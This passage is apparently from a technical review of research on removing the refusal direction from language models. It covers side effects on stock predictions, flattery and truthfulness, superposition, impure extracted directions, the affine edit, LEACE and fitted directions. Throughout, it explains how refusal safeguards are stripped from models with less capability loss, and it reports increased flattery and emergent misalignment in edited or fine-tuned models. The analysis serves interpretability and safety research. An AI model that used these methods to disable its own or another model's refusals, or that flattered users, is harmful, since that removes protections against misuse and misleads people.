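| Predictions with a one-week horizon, in points | −0.2 (−0.5 to 0.0) | −42.0 (−46.5 to −37.5) |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
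| Words of concession, such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |

Both ablated models were more optimistic. Predictions made in the same week share the same news, so Fafuła calculated the intervals by resampling whole weeks instead of individual predictions. This effectively treats the experiment as 18 observations and gives wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

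Both versions of each model saw the same evidence, so the market's rise over the period can't explain the gap. The ablated models were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Ablation didn't make them better investors, and none of the four models beat simply holding the market. The ablated Gemma model did better than the original when large Polish stocks rose and worse when they fell, as expected of a model that bets on rises more often.

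Whether ablation seemed to make the models less cautious depended on how caution was measured. Both ablated models used fewer words of uncertainty when they had to write a short argument against their own prediction. But Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly after ablation, while Qwen's rose. When asked the same question again, all four models, original and ablated, changed their prediction only 5 to 9% of the time, and Gemma was about as consistent after ablation as before.

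After ablation, Qwen became more confident and Gemma became less confident. Fafuła argues that this counts against the simple explanation that ablation only frees a model to say what it would otherwise hold back, because both models should then have become more confident. The argument depends heavily on Gemma, whose average confidence fell by less than one hundredth of the scale. The interval excludes zero, so the change is probably not chance, but it is about 14 times smaller than Qwen's increase. Gemma's change looks larger when measured by the share of predictions with a confidence of 0.6 or less, which rose from 16% to 30%, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data.

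The absence of refusals doesn't prove that the refusal direction was inactive either. An activation can have a component along r that is too small to cause a refusal but still makes the model hedge. Developers often train chat models to be careful about financial advice, and a cautious model might lean toward predicting a fall. Ablation would then remove some of that caution and make the model more optimistic. Measuring r·x on the stock prompts in the original models would test this explanation. If r·x were close to its average on other harmless prompts, the explanation would be much less plausible.

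Loss of ability is a less likely explanation. Every answer was in the required format, and Qwen followed the other instructions equally well before and after ablation. Gemma got somewhat worse at one of them, which was to name an event that would reverse its prediction. The share of its answers that included a specific price or level fell from 95% to 85%. These checks don't measure how well the models understood the briefs.

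### How far do the stock predictions generalize?

The results come from two pairs of models tested on one task, in one role and one language (Polish). Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism might be part of a more general tendency to be positive or agreeable. That would fit the increase in flattering agreement that Siu and colleagues found, but the stock task can't distinguish optimism from this more general tendency.

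Fafuła also got both ablated models from a single third party, who hasn't fully published the procedure, so the edits may have changed more than one direction. The experiment didn't include a version with a random direction removed for comparison. It is good evidence that these particular edited models differ from the originals on a task without refusals, and weaker evidence that the refusal direction itself encodes optimism.

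Of the three hypotheses that Fafuła registered before collecting the data, only the one about optimism was supported by the planned analysis. The second was that ablation would reduce the number of predictions with confidence of 0.45 or less, but all four models made almost no such predictions. The third concerned words of doubt, but the result depends on which words are counted, and Fafuła finalized the list only after the experiment. If words of uncertainty and concession both count, the ablated Gemma model expressed more doubt than the original, while the ablated Qwen model expressed less.

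A technical error also nearly spoiled the comparison. A chat model comes with a template that arranges the instructions and the user's message in the format used in its training. The ablated Gemma model's template was outdated and garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed the problem by comparing the exact tokens each version received, discarded all the results for that model and ran it again with the correct template. The table contains only the new results.

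An earlier pilot had a different fault, which was that its original and ablated models had been compressed with different software. Compression stores a model's weights with less precision. The pilot suggested that ablation removes low-confidence answers, but the clean experiment found the opposite for Gemma. Repeated questions also produced a different prediction 45% of the time in the pilot, compared with 5 to 9% in the clean experiment. Someone comparing downloaded models could easily mistake such differences for effects of ablation. The risk is smaller when researchers apply the ablation themselves and run both versions with the same software.

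### Removing refusal by training

Developers can also reduce refusals by training a model further, which can change other behavior too. Kabir and Tiganj found that fine-tuning models on harmful answers did much more damage than ablation. Llama's score on easy science questions fell from 73.9% to 42.4% after fine-tuning, whereas the ablated version scored 74.2%. Fine-tuning also caused the largest shifts on personality questionnaires and badly impaired the models' judgments about harmful requests. Ablation's effects were smaller and differed more between the two models.

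Developers train helpful-only models to follow requests without training them to refuse harmful ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7% on a measure of misaligned behavior before any further fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to the helpful-only training, which seems to have affected behavior beyond compliance. Fine-tuning the model on some datasets, including harmless ones written by people, as much as tripled its misalignment score.

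Ablation is only loosely comparable to training. Training can teach a model something new, such as to behave like an assistant with no scruples, and the model may apply that lesson elsewhere. Ablation gives the model no examples to learn from, so if an ablated model becomes more optimistic or flatters users more, the cause must be what the edit removed and how the rest of the model responds to its absence.

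## Can features that share the same space explain the damage?

Shared space can explain some of the damage, but probably only between related features. A model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't keep all their directions at right angles, so removing one direction also removes a little of others. Chance overlap is far too small to cause noticeable harm. Removing the refusal direction would damage another ability only if that ability overlapped with the direction much more than expected by chance, ordinary activations had a large component along it, or later layers magnified a small change.

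### More features than dimensions

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neural networks store features along such nearly orthogonal directions, an arrangement they call superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions appear slightly active too.

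They demonstrated superposition in a toy model, a tiny network trained on artificial data so that they knew every feature in advance. The input x is a list of feature values. The network compresses x into a shorter list h and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature's direction. The term b is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the training data, each feature is either absent (zero) or has a random value between 0 and 1. Features that are usually absent are called sparse.

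With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller example to show why sparsity matters. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, so that h is the first feature minus the second. When only the first is present, h = 1, and when only the second is present, h = −1, so the network can tell these cases apart by the sign. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel to h = 0 and the network detects neither.

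Suppose two features share a dimension, and each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are present on 0.25% of inputs, and the network gets both wrong in those cases, so it averages 0.5 mistakes per 100 inputs. If it stored only the first feature and always reported the second as absent, it would average 5 mistakes per 100 inputs. Sharing the dimension therefore leads to one-tenth as many mistakes.

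This arrangement depends on the ReLU. Without it, the network would output −1 for the first feature whenever only the second was present. Elhage and colleagues show that in a network with no ReLU, each pair of stored features adds a penalty proportional to the square of their dot product, and storing more features than dimensions never helps. With the ReLU, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active. A negative constant in b can also cancel small positive interference, though it weakens real signals too.

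In the one-dimensional example, ablation would do as much damage as possible. Both features lie along the same line, so deleting the first feature's direction would delete the second feature too.

### Which features end up close together?

The toy model's arrangement depended on which features occurred together. If features never occurred together, the model tended to store them in opposite directions, where they interfere least. If they usually occurred together, it stored them at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. With still less room, it merged them into one direction and lost the difference between them.

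*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with features taken from real text. The network had to compress and then reconstruct a list showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. When the network had 200 dimensions, words on similar subjects formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in language model training.

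Interference was often helpful in this network. "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions, so when "December" was present, the network's estimate that "Christmas" was also present went up. That estimate was usually right, because the words tend to appear together. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

If language models arrange their features in the same way, the refusal direction should overlap most with features that often accompany refusal, such as danger, warnings and moral objections, and much less with features for arithmetic or geography. Ablating it would then mostly affect behavior related to refusal, and larger overlaps would lead to larger effects.

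### How ablation changes what later layers read

Like the probe in the previous section, a neuron in a later layer reads an activation x by taking its dot product with a weight vector w. Ablation therefore changes the neuron's reading by the same amount:

−(r·x)(w·r)

The factor r·x measures how much of the refusal direction the activation contained, and w·r measures how sensitive the neuron is to that direction. If either is zero, the neuron's reading stays the same.

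Removing direction r damages an unrelated ability only if the activation has a sizeable component along r (r·x) and the weights of a neuron that supports the ability overlap sizeably with r (w·r). If an arithmetic problem produces an activation with r·x = 5, and a neuron that helps with arithmetic has w·r = 0.3, the neuron's input falls by 1.5. It falls by only 0.03 if r·x is 0.1 instead, and by only 0.05 if r·x is 5 but w·r is 0.01.

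The formula covers only the direct effect on one reading. Most transformers also rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Ablation shortens the activation, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. If the cosine between the activation and r was 0.3, the remainder grows by 1/√(1 − 0.09) − 1, or about 5%, and if it was 0.016, the remainder grows by about 0.01%.

### How much overlap does it take?

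The same formula shows how much ablation weakens another feature. Suppose a feature has unit direction f and strength a, so that it adds af to the activation. Let c be its overlap with the refusal direction, c = r·f. The feature's component along r is ac. Removing that component leaves af − acr, and the reading along f becomes

a − ac² = a(1 − c²)

The feature loses a fraction c² of its strength, where c is its overlap with r. Because the overlap is squared, small overlaps do very little damage, and a feature pointing partly away from r loses as much as one pointing toward it by the same amount.

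| Overlap with the deleted direction | Strength lost |
|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 49% |

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√4096, or about 0.016. Deleting one removes about 0.02% of the strength of a feature along the other. An overlap of 0.3 would remove 9%, but it is 19 times the typical value and practically never arises by chance. Among a million features with random directions, the one closest to r would overlap with it by only about 0.08 and lose about 0.6% of its strength. To weaken a typical feature by 9%, we would have to delete about 370 random directions.

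Features in superposition aren't necessarily spaced randomly, but even the best possible spacing barely reduces their overlap. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of d features in m dimensions, which implies an average of at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)) per pair. With 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.02%. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) correctly says that modifying one feature "inevitably perturbs others", but the unavoidable perturbation is tiny on average.

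Some pairs of features can overlap much more than the average. When 40,960 features reach the lower bound, their squared overlaps with the refusal direction add up to 10. If refusal is one of the features, it accounts for 1 of the 10, leaving 9 for the others. If that 9 were spread evenly, each would lose about 0.02% of its strength. But if 100 related features accounted for all of it, each would have an overlap of 0.3 and lose 9%, while the rest would lose nothing. The model is equally crowded in both cases, so we can't tell from crowding alone how much damage ablation will do.

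Small chance overlaps don't add up to much either. Suppose 100 features are active with strength 1 and have random directions, so the activation has a length of about 10. When any one feature is read, the others already interfere by about 10/64 ≈ 0.16. Deleting a random direction changes the reading by about (10/64) × (1/64) ≈ 0.002. A model that works despite the existing interference should hardly be affected by a change 64 times smaller.

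Repeating the ablation at every layer doesn't multiply the loss, because the first ablation removes a feature's entire component along r. Later ablations can cause further losses only by removing components that later layers newly write along r.

### Other ways to get a large effect

Removing a large component shared by all inputs could cause damage even without unusual overlap between features. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the average harmless activation had a component of 2 along r. Ablation removes this component, so the input to a neuron with w·r = 0.3 would fall by 0.6 on a typical harmless prompt, even if the component carried no information about the prompt. The neuron may have come to depend on that constant contribution during training.

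One method Siu and colleagues tested avoids this problem by setting the component to its average on harmless prompts instead of zero. Comparing it with ordinary ablation could show how much of the damage comes from the shared component. But they applied the two methods in different parts of the model, so their results can't isolate this cause.

Later layers could also amplify a small change. If a neuron becomes active only when its input exceeds a threshold, a tiny reduction can switch it off. Similarly, if two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their ranking and change the rest of the answer. But this happens only in close cases, and it should sometimes correct a mistake instead of causing one. Amplifying small random changes could therefore change many answers without making the model much worse overall.

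Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe how a later layer can become sensitive to a feature irrelevant to what it computes. When two layers both store features in superposition, the connections between the layers also overlap, which accidentally links unrelated features. They trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The useful connections were similar across networks, while the accidental ones differed. They call these results very preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

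Ablating the refusal direction could affect an unrelated neuron that is accidentally connected to it. But such connections usually hurt the network slightly or do nothing for it, so removing them shouldn't cause much harm and might even help. Ablation is most likely to do harm where the overlap reflects a real relationship between features, as in constructive interference. For example, if the network of Prieto and colleagues lost the "December" direction, it would also lose useful evidence about "Christmas".

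### Comparison with the random-direction control

If features overlap with a random direction only by chance, deleting that direction should do almost no harm. In the control experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, deleting one random direction changed MMLU scores by at most 0.6 points, which fits this prediction. But we would expect the same result in a model without superposition. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions also has a typical overlap of 0.016 with each of 4,096 orthogonal features, and deleting it removes the same 0.02% from each. The control therefore can't be used to determine whether the model uses superposition.

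The results for the refusal direction are more informative, because deleting it probably removed a larger component and still barely changed the scores of five of the six models. The simplest explanation is that quick factual recall depends little on the refusal direction.

If the larger losses in reasoning models are real, chance overlap is much too weak to explain them without strong amplification. Measuring r·x while a model works through the benchmark problems would help narrow down the cause. If r·x were close to zero throughout, neither structured overlap nor a shared component could explain the loss, and amplification would be the main remaining candidate.

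The other side effects also suggest structured overlap. Chance overlap would weaken every feature by roughly the same tiny amount, but in experiments by Siu and colleagues, social behavior changed far more than reasoning. This is only rough evidence, because the tests of social behavior and reasoning may not be equally sensitive.

### Evidence from real language models

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested whether overlap predicts side effects in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built a direction for each of 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between the words in ten pairs of opposites. They asked the models to place 360 words on each scale, for example by choosing whether a piano is more soft or more hard.

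Adding the "beautiful" direction to the activations for a word also changed the word's ratings on other scales. The more two directions overlapped, the more steering along one affected ratings on the other's scale. Both the intended effects and the side effects were smaller in the larger model, so the weaker side effects don't show that its features are more separate.

The overlaps were far larger than expected by chance. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the directions were orthogonal. The overlaps also closely matched human associations. People tended to give similar ratings on scales whose directions overlapped.

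This is good evidence for structured overlap, but it tests only one of the two factors in the ablation formula. Adding αr changes a neuron's reading by α(w·r), whatever the original activation x was. With ablation, the change also depends on r·x, so ablating r has no effect on prompts where r·x is zero, even if r overlaps heavily with another direction.

The experiment also doesn't show that a lack of space causes the features to overlap. The smaller model has 3,072 dimensions, and 32 directions need only 32 dimensions to be orthogonal. The features might overlap because the model also stores thousands of others, because placing related meanings close together helps the model, or because words like "beautiful" and "ugly" differ in more than beauty.

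Overlap also seems to predict some side effects of training. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied why training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave elsewhere. In five models, the training data that caused this had features closer to harmful ones than data that didn't cause it. When they removed the half of a training set closest to toxic features, the number of misaligned answers from Gemma-2-2B fell from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less. But having another language model pick out the bad examples worked about as well as this method, so measuring overlap may just be another way to find them.

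More direct evidence for superposition comes from the last step of a language model, which converts activations into token probabilities. Liu and colleagues (2025) treated each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between features is about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so they predicted that the part of a model's error caused by interference would fall in proportion to 1/m. In openly available models, the error fell in proportion to 1/m raised to the power 0.91 (±0.04), close to the predicted power of 1. Other mechanisms might produce a similar trend, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure the intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer refusal.

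Shi and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether superposition describes trained models. Researchers originally suspected it because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But this also happens when features are orthogonal and don't line up with individual neurons, and it can happen in networks with dimensions to spare. A decisive test would count how many features from a fixed list can be read accurately from one layer. If the count exceeded the number of dimensions, the layer would have to be using superposition. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained network they surveyed.

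### What would show that overlap causes the damage?

Siu and colleagues offer superposition only as a "candidate hypothesis" for the side effects they measured. They argue that it would explain why the effects vary so much between models and steering methods, since each model may arrange its features differently. This is weak support because almost any pattern of variation would fit the hypothesis. They say that to establish it, researchers would have to isolate the overlapping features behind each side effect and show that the steering direction includes them. They don't think researchers can do this with current measurements of activations.

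Such an experiment might start with the increase in flattery after refusal ablation. Researchers would look for a feature that normally keeps the model from flattering users, and confirm its role by strengthening and weakening it. They would measure its overlap with the refusal direction and use −(r·x)(f·r) to predict how much ablation weakens the feature. If the explanation is right, weakening the feature by that amount in the original model should increase flattery about as much as ablation does. Restoring the feature in the ablated model should reverse the increase, while an equally large change to an unrelated feature should not.

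The hardest step would be finding the right feature. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe tests on artificial data with known directions, where a sparse autoencoder recovered only 3 of 3,200 directions in one test and nearly all of them in another. If researchers found no overlapping feature in a real model, the autoencoder might have failed to recover one that was there.

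Even a successful experiment would not explain why the features overlap. It would also have to rule out a simpler explanation mentioned by Siu and colleagues, that extracted steering directions contain varying amounts of unrelated material. Suppose the refusal and caution directions are orthogonal in the model, but the extracted direction is 0.954 times the refusal direction plus 0.3 times the caution direction. Ablating it would remove 9% of the caution feature's strength, the same as if the two features overlapped by 0.3.

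## Does the extracted direction contain more than refusal?

The extracted direction very likely contains more than refusal. Difference-in-means captures everything that differs on average between harmful and harmless prompts, which may include topic, tone, format and danger as well as refusal. Ablation then sets the whole component along that direction to zero, which may be far from its usual value on ordinary text. Ablating a better estimate of the direction reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it.

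### What the subtraction leaves in

Suppose a model represents refusal along the direction b and the topic of crime along t, and the two are orthogonal. If harmful prompts average 4 units more of b and 3 units more of t than harmless ones, the difference in means is 4b + 3t. Its length is 5, so the extracted direction is

r = 0.8b + 0.6t

Now take a harmless question about the history of prisons, with an activation of 3t. Its component along r is 1.8, so ablation leaves

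3t − 1.8(0.8b + 0.6t) = 1.92t − 1.44b

The question has lost 36% of its crime signal and gained a negative refusal component. The average harmful prompt goes from 4b + 3t to zero, so a researcher who just counted refusals on such prompts would wrongly conclude that the direction contained only refusal.

Anything the two sets of prompts have in common cancels out. That may be one reason Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found nearly parallel refusal directions when they computed one separately in each language in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Researchers can use the same principle to keep unwanted material out of the direction. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), each direction comes from about 50 pairs. Both halves of a pair use the same prompt and template, but one expresses the behavior and the other suppresses it.

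When the paired prompts are less closely matched, the extracted direction includes more than the intended behavior. One example pair for formality in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts drafting a professional email about the quarter's results with texting a friend about them. The prompts also differ in medium and audience, and averaging over similar pairs, however many, would not separate these differences from formality.

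Refusal is especially hard to isolate because a request's harmfulness usually causes the refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgment of the request. A direction extracted by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts could easily contain both. If it does, ablating it would also weaken the model's recognition of harm, which might be why Kabir and Tiganj's ablated Qwen model got worse at rating harmful requests.

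Researchers can use responses to distinguish harmfulness from refusal, because a harmful answer contains harm but no refusal. *HARC* (2026) extracts harmfulness and refusal directions from a collection that includes harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals.

### How much does topic matter?

An unbalanced set of examples can produce a direction that mostly represents the examples' topic. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), using ten concepts from a steering benchmark. They sorted the examples into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. They then computed directions from each dataset using a variant of difference-in-means that subtracts the average of all the concepts' means.

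With the unbalanced data, the overlap between the extracted direction and the topic direction reached 0.849. By the formula from the previous section, ablating this direction would remove 0.849², or 72%, of the topic feature's strength. Xenos and colleagues added the direction instead of ablating it, and their score for successful, fluent steering fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they first removed the topic component from the direction, the score was 0.583. The recovery is good evidence that the topic component caused the loss.

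That imbalance was deliberate, however, and refusal datasets may be much better mixed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* examined the subjects of the prompts used to extract its eleven refusal directions. The largest subject, violence and weapons, made up only 12% of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in all eleven categories. The differences between those directions therefore can't come from subject matter alone.

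The same paper describes an experiment with prompts rewritten to keep their topic but invite a different kind of refusal. One set originally invited refusals on safety grounds and was rewritten to ask for things an AI can't do. Steering with a direction rebuilt from the rewritten prompts raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings had smaller effects of the intended kind, and two had none. The paper concludes that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing.

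That conclusion is reasonable for the differences between the eleven directions, but it doesn't settle what they have in common. Ten of them use the same pool of harmless prompts. If those prompts rarely mention violence or law, each of the ten directions could contain some of the same topic component, and comparing the directions wouldn't reveal it. The paper reports subjects only for the prompts that invite refusal. Comparing those subjects with the subjects of the harmless prompts would be more informative.

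### Why zero isn't neutral

Editing a direction that represents only one behavior can still damage the model if researchers set the component along it to the wrong value. For example, ordinary writing has some formality. Suppose ordinary inputs average 8 along a formality direction and formal inputs average 14. Setting the component to zero moves the average ordinary input by 8, which is more than the difference of 6 between the two groups, and leaves the model with activations unlike those of either group.

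Difference-in-means does not reveal this. Both groups share the 8 units, so the subtraction cancels them and they don't affect the direction it finds, but ablation still deletes them.

This point comes from Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. They argue that ablation treats the origin, where every coordinate is zero, as though it meant that the behavior was absent. But most behaviors are normally present to some degree, and typical activations often lie far from the origin. They propose measuring the behavior from a reference point x₀ instead:

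x′ = x − r(r·x) + r(r·x₀)

A function with a constant term like this is called affine. Marshall and colleagues set x₀ to the average activation on prompts without the behavior, which for refusal means harmless prompts. Siu and colleagues included this variant of ablation in their comparison. In the formality example, it moves the average formal input from 14 to 8 and leaves the average ordinary input at 8. It still erases information, since an unusually casual input at 5 would also move to 8.

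The clearest demonstration comes from a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward instead of using attention. Plain ablation of its refusal direction made it produce nonsense, while the affine edit left its output coherent. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that plain ablation changed them too much in this network, but not in Llama 2. They measured refusal, not general abilities, so their experiments don't show how much the offset contributes to milder losses in transformers.

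An offset may contribute little to the extracted directions in this literature. Ablating a direction with a large offset would change the model's outputs on harmless prompts, and Arditi and colleagues used KL divergence to reject directions that did this.

Siu and colleagues found some evidence in transformers that the affine edit has fewer side effects than plain ablation. They divided each method's effect on its target by its entanglement, so a higher ratio means fewer side effects for the same result. For refusal, the affine edit's ratio was 7.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.7 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 6.7 and 4.6 for plain ablation. Some of the advantage may come from editing less of the model, since they applied plain ablation at every layer and the affine edit at only one. Both methods still changed social behavior, where the side effects were largest to begin with, so correcting the offset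 doesn't remove them.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest change

Concept erasure means editing activations so that a chosen property can no longer be read from them. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear classifier can predict which of two groups an activation belongs to with lower expected loss than the best fixed prediction if and only if the groups have different mean activations. The proof covers the usual convex loss functions.

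A linear classifier's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if every activation were replaced by its group's mean. If the groups have the same mean, this replacement makes all the activations identical, so the classifier cannot use them to distinguish the groups.

Ordinary directional ablation already meets this condition. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the harmful mean was (5, 5), the harmless mean was (2, 1), and r was (0.6, 0.8). Ablation moves both means to (0.8, −0.6), so no further edit is needed against linear classifiers.

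The guarantee applies only to the label that separates the two sets of prompts, which is "harmful or harmless", not refusal itself. Later layers also aren't linear classifiers, so they may still detect a difference between the sets. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can keep some information if we use it to rank examples. Suppose one group scores 0, 0 and 3 and the other scores 1, 1 and 1. Both average 1, but a random member of the second group has a two-in-three chance of outscoring a random member of the first.

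Many different edits make the group means equal, and the LEACE method uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. This edit often differs from ordinary ablation, an orthogonal projection that moves each activation to the nearest vector with no component along r. The guarantee only requires equal group means, so the activations can keep a component along r.

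Belrose and colleagues give an example with four activations. We can think of the first coordinate as the topic and the second as the topic plus refusal, where topic and refusal are each 1 or −1. The topic carries no information about refusal. The two refusal groups have means (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the extracted direction is the second coordinate, r = (0, 1).

| Topic | Refusal | Original activation | After ordinary ablation | After LEACE |
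|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits make refusal unreadable, but the average squared change is 2 for ordinary ablation and 1 for LEACE. Ordinary ablation deletes the whole second coordinate, including the part that came from the topic. A neuron in a later layer that reads the topic from that coordinate then receives nothing, whereas after LEACE it still receives the correct topic.

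When there are only two groups, LEACE moves each activation along the same line as ordinary ablation but by a different distance:

x′ = x − r(s·(x − m))

Here m is the average activation, and s is a vector that corrects for correlations between features. In the example m is zero and s is (−1, 1), so s·x subtracts the topic from the second coordinate and leaves only refusal. Ordinary ablation uses r·x, which still includes the topic. The two methods agree when the component along r averages zero and can't be predicted from the rest of the activation.

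The choice of erasure method can make a large difference in a language model. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer, then measured the models' error in predicting text, in bits per byte. For LLaMA 7B, the error was 0.69 before the edit, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after an orthogonal projection that also met the guarantee. Erasing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. LEACE did less damage than the orthogonal projection in all seven models they tested. Someone who tried only the projection would greatly overestimate how much the models depend on part of speech, and measurements of refusal ablation could have the same flaw. The projection also ignored the offset, so we can't tell how much of the extra damage came from correlated features.

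In preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE gave no better control over refusal and often made the results worse. One possible reason is that LEACE, although it minimizes the average change to activations, can make an activation longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. Belrose and colleagues found that in some models, repeated use of LEACE made activations grow without limit until they added a correction.

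LEACE also doesn't account for which parts of an activation matter, so a small change to an important part could do more harm than a large change to a part the model doesn't use. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a later method, SPLINCE, that gives the same guarantee while preserving the relationship between the activations and one chosen task. It can protect an ability only if researchers name it in advance.

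### Directions fitted to preserve harmless behavior

If impure directions cause some of the damage, a purer direction should remove refusal with less damage. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this in seven chat models. They fitted directions to control refusal while preserving the model's behavior on harmless prompts, then compared each one with a difference-in-means direction from the same layer of the same model.

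The table shows TruthfulQA scores before and after ablation. The last column is the share of the loss that the fitted direction avoided.

| Model | Original | Difference-in-means | Fitted direction | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
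| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

The seven models avoided an average of 40% of their loss. The average loss fell from 5.6 points to 3.1, a slightly larger cut of 44%, because the models that had lost the most tended to avoid a larger share. The alternative directions removed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions did, so the improvement isn't simply the result of a weaker edit.

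The gains of 0.3 to 4.6 points are small for a test of this length, but all seven models improved. If the models were independent, that would happen by chance only about 1% of the time (1/2⁷), though they come from three families. Difference-in-means did little damage on other benchmarks, so there was less to recover. The clearest recovery was on MMLU, where Llama 3 8B lost 2.6 points with difference-in-means and gained 0.1 with the fitted direction.

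Part of the damage therefore comes from imprecise estimation. At the very least, a model can stop refusing without losing that much truthfulness. It's less certain that the fitted direction is a purer version of the original one. Several directions can control refusal in the same model, so the fitting may have found one that works through a somewhat different mechanism and happens to affect other abilities less.

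### What might the remaining loss mean?

Better estimation might reduce the remaining 3.1 points. The fitting procedure preserved the model's behavior only on the harmless prompts it used, which were general instructions. If those prompts rarely covered TruthfulQA's more sensitive subjects, the fitted direction could still contain information the model uses to answer questions about them.

The model may use a single component both to refuse and to give guarded answers, as Arditi and colleagues' explanation of the TruthfulQA loss implies. In that case, no estimate of the direction could separate the two. Or refusal might have its own component, which later layers use to determine whether the model adds a warning or rejects a false premise. Ablating even a pure refusal direction would then change those answers, because the later layers would lose one of their inputs.

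Wollschläger and colleagues also varied how strongly the fitting had to preserve harmless behavior, using Qwen 2.5 3B. At first, stronger preservation reduced the average loss on four benchmarks and barely affected the removal of refusal. Beyond a certain point, the fitted direction no longer removed refusal effectively. We would expect this if refusal and some harmless behavior share a component. It could also happen because the fitting procedure stops working when one requirement dominates the others, and testing one model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

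A more direct test would refit the direction, including harmless questions about conspiracies and stereotypes among the prompts on which the model's behavior must stay the same, and measure the drop in score on held-out TruthfulQA questions. If the drop disappeared and the model still stopped refusing, whatever the original direction contained besides refusal was mostly estimation error. If removing any direction that stopped refusals also lowered the score, a shared component or a dependence in later layers would be more likely.

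## Is refusal stored as one direction, separate from everything else?

Refusal probably isn't stored as one direction, and how separate it is from other abilities varies between models. A single direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests, but other directions can control them too, and many refusals made for other reasons remain after researchers remove that direction. Side effects alone don't show how separate refusal is, because removing a direction can damage abilities stored elsewhere and leave intact abilities stored in the same place.

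### Three pictures of refusal

The finding by Arditi and colleagues suggests the simplest picture, in which each model has one refusal direction that later layers use to determine whether to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues describe a cone, a region of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues propose that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, and that each kind also uses specialized features of its own.

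All three accounts allow for one direction that controls refusals of harmful requests. They differ on how many other directions could do the same, and on whether that direction also controls other kinds of refusal, such as declining a request because it is incomplete.

### Comparing eleven kinds of refusal

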